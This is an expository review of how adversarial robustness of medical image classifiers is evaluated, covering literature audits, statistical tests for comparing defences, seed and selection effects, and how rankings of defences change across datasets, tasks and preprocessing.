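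Another advantage of a copied figure is that anybody can trace it. Reading the original papers was enough to reveal the errors in Ashraf and colleagues' table, because Pal and colleagues had reported 4 correct answers out of 54 and Tripathi and Mishra had reported the accuracy of each network under each attack. If a baseline is re-run and no code or predictions are released, a reader who doubts the result can only run the experiment again.

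## Audits and statistical checks of published results

To check one comparison table, a reader has to go through half a dozen original papers. A literature audit extends this checking to a whole field. Auditors collect papers by a fixed rule and record the same features of each, such as its dataset, attack and metric, so that anyone can count how many papers report tests under similar conditions. A separate statistical check is useful because two results can differ by chance even when the conditions are identical.

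### Sixteen papers on chest X-rays

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, audited the field to which most of Ashraf and colleagues' baselines belong. They started from two surveys, one by Apostolidis and Papakostas and one by Kaviani, Han and Sohn, and collected the peer-reviewed work on chest X-ray classifiers from 2018 onwards. This gave 16 papers, the latest from 2021. For each they recorded the dataset and number of classes, the attacker's knowledge, the networks, any defence, the attacks and the metrics. (Their text mentions seven criteria, but the table has these six.)

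Nine of the 16 papers studied a two-class task. Ghamizi and colleagues think this makes classifiers look too robust, because a classifier that can assign several diseases at once is easier to attack. Every paper used a single chest X-ray dataset, and nine tested a single network architecture. Only five considered an attacker with less than full knowledge. Seven tested a defence. The audit rates two of these, both forms of adversarial training, as strong and the other five as broken or weak.

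Sixteen papers make 120 possible pairs, and the audit's table has enough detail to count how many of them match. Each row of the count below adds a requirement to those above it. NIH is the ChestX-ray14 collection, and "COVID" and "pneumonia" are the audit's own labels.

| Requirement added | NIH pairs | COVID pairs | Pneumonia pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset label | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
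| Same number of classes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Same attacker knowledge | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| At least one attack in common | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| At least one metric in common | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A defence in both papers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the 120 pairs of papers match on dataset, task, attacker knowledge, attack and metric, and only one of those five could support a comparison of defences. This result depends little on how strictly one reads the table. One of the NIH pairs in the second row consists of two papers with no class count, but that pair does not match on metric anyway. All 16 papers include a white-box test, so one could also treat every pair as matching on attacker knowledge. Twelve pairs would then match on everything before the metric, but only the same five would also match on the metric.

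The seven papers with a defence form 21 pairs, of which three share a dataset label. In the pneumonia pair, one paper reports AUC and the other reports the attack success rate. The NIH pair consists of adversarial training and a detector, for which the audit lists no metric. That leaves the COVID pair, which consists of Tripathi and Mishra's grey-scale transformation and a classifier that Hirano, Koga and Takemoto retrained on adversarial examples in a 2020 paper.

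Even this pair is doubtful. The 2020 paper tested COVID-Net, which is not among Tripathi and Mishra's three networks. According to the audit, both papers used FGSM and PGD, but the title of the COVID-Net paper refers to *universal* attacks, in which a single perturbation has to work on every image. This is harder for the attacker than computing a new perturbation for each X-ray. The audit's dataset label, "COVID", is also loose, since it covers both Pal and colleagues' 268 X-rays and Tripathi and Mishra's 1,125. A stricter count would probably leave no pair of comparable defences.

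The audit contains some errors. Its entry for an attack paper by Yao and colleagues cites a paper on domain adaptation instead. It lists Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues as having no defence, although they tested average pooling as one. Ghamizi and colleagues also write that the 14 papers with potentially strong attacks, such as PGD, used very few steps and a limited budget, but one of the 14, by Tripathi and Mishra, used a large PGD budget of 0.3.

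### Missing budgets, steps and preprocessing

The audit's table doesn't list ε, the number of attack steps or preprocessing, so the five matching pairs are an upper limit. Listing ε would separate Tripathi and Mishra's PGD from most others, and listing preprocessing would show whether two ε values were on the same pixel scale.

Two recent reviews from outside medicine describe a similar difficulty. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026) reviews 50 papers on adversarial attacks and defences for networked industrial equipment. It notes that researchers evaluate defences on different datasets and under different attack models, and that the differences between datasets make results hard to compare across studies. *A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (2026) does not pool results in a meta-analysis because the studies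 differ in their budgets, attacker capabilities, data and rules for setting a detector's threshold. Neither review is about medical images, so they do not show how often papers in that field omit ε.

A coarse audit can miss such omissions. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) examines 32 studies of attacks that change one or very few pixels, and rates the reproducibility of each as "yes" or "partial", with no option for "no". Most are rated "yes". A single rating covers implementation details, code and general transparency. If a study shared its code but left out a setting needed for a later comparison, the rating would not show which setting was missing.

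Complete reporting takes little space. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026), a study of networks that turn medical images into sequences of codes, lists its PGD settings in a few lines of an appendix: an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 out of 255, 50 steps and a learning rate of 0.01. It also reports using 256 test images per dataset and releases the code and trained models.

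The quality of a paper's reporting does not show how strong its defence is; finding that out requires running the defence. If a paper omits ε, its robust accuracy of 70% might come from a trivial attack or a severe one, so a reader cannot compare it with a rival's figure, but the defence may still be excellent. Good reporting does not guarantee strength either. Croce and Hein lowered the accuracy of nearly every model they tested, including many whose papers stated the norm and budget precisely. Ghamizi and colleagues judged five defences "broken or weak" without attacking them again. Their verdict is about kinds of defence, informed by what happened to similar ones on natural images, and does not establish whether a particular defence is weak.

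### How far apart two accuracies must be

An accuracy measured on a test set is an estimate of the accuracy on all similar images, and another sample of images would have given a slightly different number. If p is the accuracy and n the number of test images, the *standard error*, the typical size of this variation, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Ashraf and colleagues tested on 300 attacked images for each budget and found accuracies of about 33%. The standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 300) = 0.027. A measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is 33% ± 5.3 points, or roughly 28% to 38%. All thirty of their accuracies under attack fall in that range.

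The width of a 95% confidence interval for accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images, so halving it takes four times as many images. The interval is widest at 50% accuracy, where a test set of 240 images (the size of the fundus-photograph set in one benchmark of defences) gives a margin of 6.3 percentage points either way.

The formula also fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Pal and colleagues' classifier got 53 of 54 clean images right, and the simple interval around 98% extends to nearly 102%. The Wilson interval, which corrects for this, runs from 90% to 99.7%. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared such methods on 24 medical tasks and found that a reliable interval may need from a few dozen to several thousand images. An average that gives each class equal weight needs more images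 than plain accuracy does, as expected, since a rare class supplies few images. All of these methods assume that the images are independent, which is not true of several X-rays of the same child, and these provide less information than the same number of X-rays from different children.

If two defences were tested on separate sets of images, the uncertainty in the difference between their accuracies includes the sampling error of both. For example, if defence A gets 156 of 300 images right (52%) and defence B gets 141 of another 300 (47%), the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 4.1 points. A's lead is therefore 5 points with a 95% margin of error of 8 points, so B may be the better defence.

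A test that compares both defences on the *same* images can be much more sensitive. Only images that one defence gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. The two invented cases below have identical accuracies.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences that mostly agree | 136 | 20 | 5 | 139 |
| Defences that often disagree | 86 | 70 | 55 | 89 |

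McNemar's test treats each image that only one of the two defences classifies correctly as a coin toss. If the defences were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would occur only 0.4% of the time, while one at least as uneven as 70 to 55 would occur about 21% of the time. Both splits give a five-point lead on 300 images, but only the first is convincing evidence of a difference, and readers can't tell from the two accuracies alone which split produced the lead.

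White-box attacks complicate pairing slightly because the attacker produces a different altered X-ray for each defence, but the results can still be paired by the original X-ray. A paired test needs the outcome for each image, and a copied baseline gives only the total. A researcher who copies a baseline therefore cannot use the more sensitive paired test, even when both papers used the same images. Publishing a list of which images the defence got right would remove this obstacle with very little effort.

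*Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* (2026) uses a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, to evaluate defences for a model that outlines nodules. The Dice similarity coefficient (DSC) measures how well each outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 to 1. Because each image has a score instead of a right or wrong answer, the test can take into account the size of the change on each image as well as its direction. Simple preprocessing recovered up to 36% of the DSC lost to attacks on the pixels. The study found no statistically significant recovery against an attack on the image's frequencies, and none of three defences reached significance against a further black-box attack called SimBA. The study concludes only that it had not demonstrated a recovery, and this careful wording matters because a defence that helps a little can fail such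 a test if there are too few images.

### Training runs and the best of many results

The standard error above describes one trained model. Retraining the same defence with a different random seed would change the initial weights and the order of the images, and so change the robust accuracy. André and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about how well a particular trained model performs on new images from uncertainty about how well the training method tends to perform. A claim that defence A beats defence B is normally about the method, so a single run of each is weak evidence, however many test images there are.

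Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, measured the variation between seeds. They trained four small networks on each of seven medical datasets, with 50 images per class and five seeds, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. On the pneumonia dataset under PGD, a network called ABMIL scored 0.309 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.068 between seeds. Their own network, ZACH-ViT, scored 0.231 with a standard deviation of 0.011. If the runs are independent, the standard error of this difference is

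√( 0.068²/5 + 0.011²/5 ) = 0.031

With so few runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.7 standard errors either side of the estimate, which puts the lead at 0.078 ± 0.084. Even a lead this large could therefore be due to the random seeds. Judging by the standard deviations, a single run of ABMIL could easily have scored 0.24 or 0.38, whereas ZACH-ViT's score barely changed between runs.

Ranks do not show such uncertainty. ZACH-ViT has the best average rank under FGSM, 2.00 against 2.43 for the runner-up, but its printed score is the best on only one of the seven datasets. Its lead there was 0.002, with standard deviations of 0.015 and 0.011. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero state that they ran no formal significance test and advise caution about small differences.

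Choosing which result to report can add more error than the random seeds do. Suppose a defence with no effect is tested on three classifiers at five budgets, with 300 images each time and accuracies near those in Ashraf and colleagues' study. Each of the 15 measured recoveries has a true value of zero and a standard error of about 4 points. The largest of 15 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average 1.74 standard errors above the true value, so the best recovery would be about 7 points, and a paper could accurately report that the defence "recovers up to 7%".

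Each recovery in Ashraf and colleagues' comparison table is the best of 15 results. These recoveries exceed the averages by about 4 points for PGD and 6 for FGSM, which is no more than selecting the best result would produce. The expected excess is somewhat smaller than 7 points because results that share the same X-rays are correlated. Selection doesn't explain the averages themselves, but it means that only the averages are comparable with another paper's average.

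Running many significance tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If a team runs 15 independent tests at the 5% level on a useless defence, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. To limit this risk, the ultrasound study uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three defences, the p-value must be below 0.05/3, or 0.0167.

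Another remedy is to choose settings on one set of images and report results on another. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* uses one part of its data to train the defences and choose their settings, and reports all defence results on the other part. A setting that scored best by luck on the selection images has no such advantage on the new ones, so its score there is a fair estimate.

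An attacker can choose among several attacks, so it makes sense to report the worst result over them. The defender has to choose a classifier and a defence before the attack and can't choose the attack budget, so the best result over several budgets doesn't represent performance in use.

### Outperformance claims in medical imaging

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined how often claims of superiority hold up once chance is taken into account. They studied medical imaging in general, without adversarial attacks. They reviewed all the papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing, whose main task was classification (126 papers) or segmentation (221). Pairs of researchers extracted the data independently. More than 80% of the papers printed the best result in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers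 and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the lead was statistically significant. An earlier audit of the same conference's segmentation papers, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), found only one that reported confidence intervals.

For each paper with enough data, the team estimated the *probability of a false claim*, meaning the probability that the second-ranked method is in truth at least as good as the first. For classification, let a and b be the two reported accuracies and q the share of images that both methods get right, which the team calls *congruence*. The numbers of images that only one method gets right are then

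x_A = n(a − q) and x_B = n(b − q)

McNemar's test uses these disagreements. The Bayesian calculation first treats every combination of true rates as equally likely, then updates on x_A and x_B to give the probability that the true rate of "only A right" is no higher than that of "only B right". This probability can't exceed 50%, because A came out ahead. In the two invented cases above, it is about 0.1% for the defences that mostly agree and 9% for those that often disagree.

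Published papers rarely state q, so the team estimated it by running five network architectures on 12 medical tasks, including fundus photographs, CT, skin images and X-rays. The median q was 0.67. This let them assess 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers. The probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

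The 86% is the share of papers in which the probability of a false claim exceeds the usual 5% threshold, not the share of claims that are false. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many claims are false. Of the 43 classification papers, about 25 have a 30% to 50% probability of a false claim, 12 have a probability between 5% and 30%, and six are below 5%. Adding up the low and high ends of these ranges gives an expected total of 8 to 16 false claims, or 19% to 38% of the papers, which is still serious.

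Small leads are the main cause. The median gap between the two best methods was one percentage point, and the median classification paper had 500 test images. To support a one-point lead, Christodoulou and colleagues calculate, a test set would have to be at least eight times as large. A rough rule gives a similar answer. If d is the true lead and D the share of images on which exactly one method is right, bringing the probability of a false claim down to about 5% takes

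n ≈ 2.7 · D / d²

A one-point lead between two defences that disagree on 15% of images needs about 4,050 images. A five-point lead with 40% disagreement needs about 430.

The estimate of q is the weak point of the method. Two classifiers with accuracies of 95% and 94% must both be right on at least 89% of the images, so a congruence (q) of 0.67 is impossible. In such cases Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, here 0.89, which assumes that the two classifiers never misclassify the same image. Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same difficult images. With 500 test images, the assumption gives a false-claim probability of about 25%, compared with about 11% if both classifiers misclassify the same 4% of images. The team repeated the analysis with lower and higher values of q and reached the same general conclusion, but they made the same adjustment each time.

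The adjustment errs in the other direction below 67% accuracy, and robust accuracies are often that low. For the hypothetical defences A and B, with accuracies of 52% and 47%, the nearest possible value of q is 0.47. At that value, B never succeeds where A fails, and the estimated probability of a false claim falls to about 1 in 65,000, although the true figure could be 9%. Anyone who applies the method to robust accuracies should measure q instead of using the median.

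The sample is only 43 papers, so the 86% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, by the standard-error formula. The team has not published its data on individual papers, to protect their authors' reputations, so outsiders can't check the entries. The website for the group's online tool, Claims Reloaded, lists the work as a preprint on its *Publication and Citation* page. The calculation also covers only the chance involved in drawing test images, not the effect of training seeds or of researchers tuning their own method more than the baseline.

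The method cannot be applied to copied baselines when the two papers used different images, because then there is no q to measure. Larger test sets would not fix such a comparison, because they would reduce the sampling error in both accuracies but not the effect of the different attacks, budgets and preprocessing. A very large sample could make a difference between two test conditions look like a highly significant difference between two defences.

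## Experiments that change the dataset, modality or task

A copied baseline often comes from a different dataset, and sometimes from a different kind of image. Researchers can measure how much this matters by changing only the images and keeping the attack and network fixed. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) did this for undefended classifiers in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on natural photographs for each of three two-class tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina (fundus images), collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays, and melanoma in magnified photographs of skin (dermoscopy). All attacks were white-box, with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

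| | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| Clean AUC | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Without a defence, the skin classifier is 28 points more accurate than the chest X-ray classifier under FGSM. The skin classifier's 30% accuracy needs a small correction, because the printed figure, 29.98%, fits 140 of the 467 skin images it classified correctly before the attack. Over all 533 test images, its accuracy is 26%. The lead disappears under PGD, but PGD at this budget defeats all three classifiers, so it can't rank their robustness.

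Ma and colleagues conclude that medical images are easier to attack than natural ones, which often need a budget above 8/255. They took the 8/255 from an earlier study of *targeted* attacks, whereas their own attacks were untargeted and their classifiers had only two classes. It is harder to push a photograph into one particular wrong class out of a thousand than to push an X-ray into the only other class. Their loss plots are better evidence because they cover both kinds of image. The loss rises much more steeply around the medical images, which they attribute mainly to networks that are too large for the task.

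### Two, three and four classes

Adding classes lowered accuracy under attack even when all the X-rays came from one collection. Ma and colleagues built three tasks from ChestX-ray14, starting with no finding against pneumothorax, then adding masses and then nodules. At a budget of 0.3/255, accuracy under FGSM was 16.3% with two classes, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Under PGD it was 0.56%, 0.30% and 0.08%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94% to 84%, but far too little to explain the drop under attack.

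Each added class gives the attacker another wrong answer to aim for. Masses and nodules also differ mainly in size, so the four-class task includes two diagnoses that are easy to confuse, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of their similarity. The CW (Carlini and Wagner) attack doesn't follow the pattern, leaving 0.5% accuracy with two classes, 1.8% with three and 0.2% with four. Ghamizi and colleagues write that vulnerability seems to decrease as labels are added, which is the opposite of what they found.

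### Chance level and constant classifiers

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on two equally common classes, but on four it is a third of the way from guessing (25%) to perfection. For K classes and an accuracy a, that position is

(a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This correction assumes that all classes are equally common. If 94 of every 100 X-rays are normal, a classifier that always predicts "normal" is 94% accurate. No attack can lower that accuracy, but the classifier never detects disease. So a defence that only pushes a classifier towards the most common class can look very effective.

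A constant classifier can be detected with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the recalls for each class. Its recall is 1 for one class and 0 for the others, so with K classes it scores exactly 1/K. It can also be detected with AUC, which is 0.5 because the classifier gives every image the same score.

The chest X-ray classifier in Ma and colleagues' study had a clean accuracy of 94% but an AUC of only 0.61. A likely reason is that nearly all the images were labelled "no finding", although the paper lists only the size of each dataset, not of each class. The classifier did not give the same answer to every input, because PGD reversed all its correct answers. But if someone defended it and reported a robust accuracy of 90%, the first thing to check would be how many cases of pneumothorax it still found.

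### Eighteen labels on three collections of X-rays

The experiments that Ghamizi and colleagues ran alongside their audit are closer to clinical practice, where one X-ray can show several diseases. They used three public test collections, NIH (ChestX-ray14), CheXpert and PadChest, and six DenseNet-121 networks without defences. Three of the networks were each trained on one of these collections, a fourth on all three combined, and the other two on MIMIC and RSNA respectively. Each network output a score for each of 18 labels. The main attack was PGD with a budget of 1/255 and 25 steps, on 5,120 images from each test collection.

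Ordinary accuracy needs a single right answer, so Ghamizi and colleagues introduced *k-robust accuracy*. Let T be the k highest-ranked true labels and P the k labels that the network scores highest on the attacked image. The score for that image is

|T ∩ P| / k

If an X-ray shows atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), infiltration and effusion, and the attacked network's top three are pneumothorax, atelectasis and effusion, the score for k = 3 is 2/3. Ordinary accuracy would give no credit here. However, the true labels in a collection such as NIH are only yes or no, and the definition doesn't specify how to break ties. It doesn't say which disease ranks first when an image has three, or which two absent diseases complete the top three when an image has one. Guessing would score k/18 on average, or 5.6% for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3.

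The table gives the white-box results in per cent, with k = 1 before the slash and k = 3 after it.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8 / 21.4 | 34.4 / 43.0 | 3.3 / 13.9 |
| CheXpert | 1.6 / 6.3 | 0.9 / 9.0 | 1.3 / 19.5 |
| PadChest | 8.3 / 34.9 | 11.8 / 22.7 | 12.1 / 53.6 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 / 27.9 | 5.7 / 40.8 | 17.5 / 49.3 |
| RSNA | 8.1 / 21.2 | 5.4 / 17.0 | 7.2 / 16.4 |
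| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest | 4.8 / 32.1 | 5.6 / 19.1 | 8.6 / 37.7 |

For k = 1, the NIH network scores 34% on CheXpert images and 3% on PadChest images under the same attack and budget. It is the best of the six networks on two collections and among the worst on the third. Networks don't reliably score higher on the kind of data they were trained on, since the CheXpert network has its lowest k = 1 score on CheXpert.

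The order changes again with k. On NIH images, the NIH network ranks first for k = 1 and the PadChest network ranks first for k = 3. Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that mixing collections makes a network less robust. That holds for k = 1, but for k = 3 the network trained on the mixture was the most robust on NIH images when they averaged over attacks made on all six networks.

Which architecture performs better also depends on the data. With both networks trained on the mixture, DenseNet-121 outperformed ResNet-50 on NIH images for k = 1 (4.8% to 3.3%), but ResNet-50 did better on PadChest images (11.4% to 8.6%). On CheXpert, DenseNet-121 did better for k = 1 and ResNet-50 for k = 3. These gaps are larger than the sampling error for 5,120 images, though each network was trained only once.

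Some of the k = 1 scores may have little to do with the attack. As the budget rose from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the k = 3 score fell from 34.6% to 13%, as expected, but the k = 1 score rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger budget. At the smallest budget, scores stayed near 30% with 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps.

The results for transferred attacks are just as odd. For k = 1, the network trained on the mixture scored 4.8% under an attack on its own weights but only 2.3 to 2.5% under attacks made for the other five networks, though those attacks should have been weaker. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) found that, for fundus images, chest X-rays and tissue samples, transferred attacks weaken considerably when the two networks are trained on different data. One explanation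 is that the networks' first choice seldom matched the recorded label even before the attack, partly because of the ties. The tables don't include the clean k-accuracies needed to check this.

### Errors that matter more than others

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike. Ghamizi and colleagues' *risk* metric gives more weight to a wrong diagnosis that rarely occurs together with the original one. In the NIH data, infiltration often accompanies atelectasis but seldom pneumothorax, so an attack that turns infiltration into pneumothorax counts as worse. If pⱼ is the network's score for label j on the attacked image, and cⱼ is a weight that is high when label j rarely occurs with the network's original first choice, then

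risk = Σ pⱼ cⱼ

They also changed the attack to aim for these rare combinations. This lowered the NIH network's k = 1 score on NIH images from 13.8% to about 3%, and the combined network's k = 3 score from 32% to about 11%.

The NIH network had the lowest risk, at 0.17 to 0.18, compared with 0.27 to 0.28 for the PadChest network. But the weights come from NIH, so they reflect the disease combinations that the NIH network had learned. A mistaken diagnosis is also not necessarily more dangerous when the disease seldom accompanies another. Since the formula adds up the network's scores, a network that gives every disease a score near zero would have almost no risk.

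The RSNA network shows a similar problem with mean squared error. Its outputs changed least under the new attack, so it had the smallest error and was the most robust by that measure. But its k-robust accuracy was zero for both values of k, and its AUC was 0.5. One would expect all three results from a network that hardly responds to the image.

### A ranking that changed with the dataset

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, tested adversarial training with PGD on networks of different sizes. The tasks were detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, detecting melanoma in dermoscopy images, and sorting optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are cross-sections of the retina, into four classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on clean images and then under PGD. The budgets appear to be in grey levels out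 of 255.

| Network | Chest X-ray, ε = 10 | Dermoscopy, ε = 1 | OCT, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 94.0 / 82.1 | 88.1 / 82.4 | 78.1 / 47.3 |
| ResNet-20 | 88.3 / 74.1 | 89.6 / 74.5 | 71.0 / 62.6 |
| ResNet-32 | 84.9 / 73.0 | 88.0 / 80.0 | 62.8 / 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 / 61.1 | 89.6 / 74.9 | 88.7 / 68.0 |

The smallest network, ResNet-8, is 21 points ahead of the largest on chest X-rays and 21 points behind it on OCT. Rodriguez and colleagues attacked about 150 images per class, so the standard error of either difference is roughly 3 to 4 points, and sampling error can't explain the reversal. On dermoscopy, ResNet-8's small lead over ResNet-32 could be due to chance.

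The reversal may have little to do with whether the images show retinas or lungs, because several other conditions changed with the dataset. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the networks with perturbation budgets of 3/255 for chest X-rays, 1/255 for dermoscopy and 10/255 for OCT. They tested the X-ray networks at over three times their training budget, the skin networks at their training budget, and the OCT networks at less than half of theirs. Training at 10/255 is demanding, and Mądry and colleagues had found that networks need extra capacity to withstand strong attacks. That would favour ResNet-50 on OCT, where it also had by far the highest clean accuracy.

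The attack also differed, because it always targeted the class that the network considered least likely. With two classes, this is the other class, but with four it is the least likely of three wrong classes, which is usually harder to reach. Chance accuracy also falls from 50% with two classes to 25% with four. ResNet-50's 61% on chest X-rays is therefore 22% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, while ResNet-8's 47% on OCT is 30% of the way, so ResNet-8 did better by that measure.

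### Results on MedMNIST in 2026

MedMNIST is a public collection of datasets of small medical images in a common format, which makes it easier to vary only the data. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) used the same network, 32 by 32 pixel images and adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 on five of these datasets. They tuned settings such as the learning rate separately for each dataset, then tested with AutoAttack at the same budget. The last column of the table applies the correction for chance to their robust balanced accuracy.

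| Dataset | Classes | Clean balanced accuracy | Robust balanced accuracy | Position between chance and perfection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-ray) | 2 | 83.7% | 73.9% | 48% |
| OrganSMNIST (abdominal CT) | 11 | 73.7% | 67.9% | 65% |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 2 | 74.8% | 64.8% | 30% |
| OctMNIST (retinal OCT) | 4 | 72.6% | 59.0% | 45% |
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 9 | 76.1% | 57.5% | 52% |

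The same defence scores from 57% to 74%, depending on the data. If one paper tested it on PneumoniaMNIST and another on PathMNIST, the first could report a 16-point advantage for the same defence. The correction moves PathMNIST from last place to second and PneumoniaMNIST from first to third. Even the corrected figures aren't fully comparable, because AutoAttack has to be altered to run on a two-class task and may have been weaker on the pneumonia and breast images.

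Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero compared four small undefended networks on seven MedMNIST datasets and found that the best network varied by dataset. Under PGD, ABMIL had the best average rank. It came first on the breast, pneumonia, OCT and abdominal CT images but last on blood cells and tissue samples, where Minimal-ViT came first. The paper's text describes ABMIL as the strongest network on blood cells under FGSM, but it was also last by the printed scores, at 0.110 against 0.170 for Minimal-ViT.

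On blood cells, ABMIL kept the largest share of its clean score under PGD (44%, against 30% for Minimal-ViT) because its clean score was so low (0.232, against 0.502). Its first places under PGD are also less meaningful than they look, because on at least three of the seven datasets every network did worse than a classifier that gives every image the same label. On OCT, ABMIL leads with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.040, while such a classifier gets 0.10 on four equally common classes. On the two binary tasks, every network's AUC was below the 0.5 that such a classifier gets.

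### Whether the order of defences survives

Published comparisons could still rank defences correctly if changing the data raises or lowers every defence's accuracy by a similar amount. Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026) provide the best support for this view in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*. They tested their defence, Robust-MAIL, and six earlier ones on six datasets under the same attacks. The table gives accuracy under PGD.

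| Dataset | Robust-MAIL | Best earlier defence | Worst earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | 65.6% | 60.8% (CAP) | 48.3% (DBN) |
| Tuberculosis chest X-rays | 90.5% | 86.2% (CAP) | 72.5% (DBN) |
| CBIS-DDSM (mammograms) | 54.3% | 52.3% (CAP) | 40.3% (DBN) |
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 45.7% | 43.4% (CAP) | 38.4% (DBN) |
| OrganAMNIST (abdominal CT) | 44.2% | 42.3% (CTRW) | 38.7% (DBN) |
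| CNMC-2019 (blood cells) | 84.4% | 82.3% (CAP) | 69.1% (DBN) |

Robust-MAIL's accuracy varies by 46 points between datasets, but the same defence ranks first and the same one ranks last on every dataset. All seven defences rank in the same order on the skin, tissue and blood cell datasets. The gap between first and last is 5.5 points on abdominal CT and 18 on tuberculosis X-rays.

Robust-MAIL's first place is the least convincing part of this stable order, since its designers had a strong incentive to tune it well on all six datasets. They had no such incentive for the earlier defences, so the consistency of DBN and CAP is more convincing. All 42 accuracies under AutoAttack are also higher than those under PGD, although AutoAttack contains two versions of PGD and should be the harsher test. Dhar and colleagues class AutoAttack as a black-box attack, which may mean that they didn't run it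 on the defended networks' own gradients. Robust-MAIL also adds random filters and noise to the network, which can make gradient-based attacks less effective. The stable order could therefore partly reflect how much each defence hinders this particular PGD attack.

Ma and colleagues' tests of detectors also suggest that rankings hold across modalities. One detector, based on the distances between an image's features and those of its nearest neighbours, had an AUC under FGSM of 0.94 on fundus images, 0.78 on chest X-rays and 0.65 on dermoscopy. Another, based on how densely the features of clean images cluster around the image, stayed at 0.99 or above on all three. However, the attacks targeted only the classifier and were not designed to evade either detector.

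Large differences between defences seem to hold up better than small ones when the data change. In Rodriguez and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by more than 60 points on chest X-rays, 73 on dermoscopy and 46 on OCT. Without it, Mouton and colleagues' networks scored practically zero under AutoAttack on all five datasets. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that adversarial training will beat no defence in another modality. It is much less safe to assume that two versions of adversarial training will keep the same order, as the reversal between ResNet-8 and ResNet-50 shows. Rankings also change between fundus and skin images in a benchmark that retrains every defence.

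Tuning is one reason a ranking of defences may not carry over to another dataset. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies fast versions of adversarial training that use a single attack step. These can suffer *catastrophic overfitting*, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises. Several methods avoid this only with settings tuned to the dataset and network, so a method that does best on one dataset may fail completely on the next. Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings for their own method on natural and medical images, and ran each rival with the single best configuration from its published work. This is a fair test of methods meant to be used without tuning, but it can't show how well the rivals would have done if tuned for the medical images.

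Even if the defences ranked in the same order on every dataset, a baseline copied from another dataset would still be misleading. If a reader compared DBN's 72.5% on tuberculosis X-rays from one paper with Robust-MAIL's 45.7% on PathMNIST from another, the worst of the seven defences would appear to beat the best by 27 points.

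## Experiments that change preprocessing and the scale of the perturbation

Experiments in two papers can use the same images and the same stated perturbation budget ε and still be different tests. Software converts, clips, shrinks and rescales a scanner's saved image before it reaches the classifier, and ε has a definite size at only one point in that sequence.

### From the scanner's file to the classifier

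Medical scanners usually save images in the DICOM format, often with 12 bits per pixel (4,096 grey levels) rather than the 8 bits of ordinary image files. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a typical conversion for chest X-rays. The software rescales each image's pixel values so that the darkest becomes 0 and the brightest becomes 1, rounds the result to 8 bits and shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels. It then copies the grey channel into three, because the pretrained network takes colour images, and normalises each channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation.

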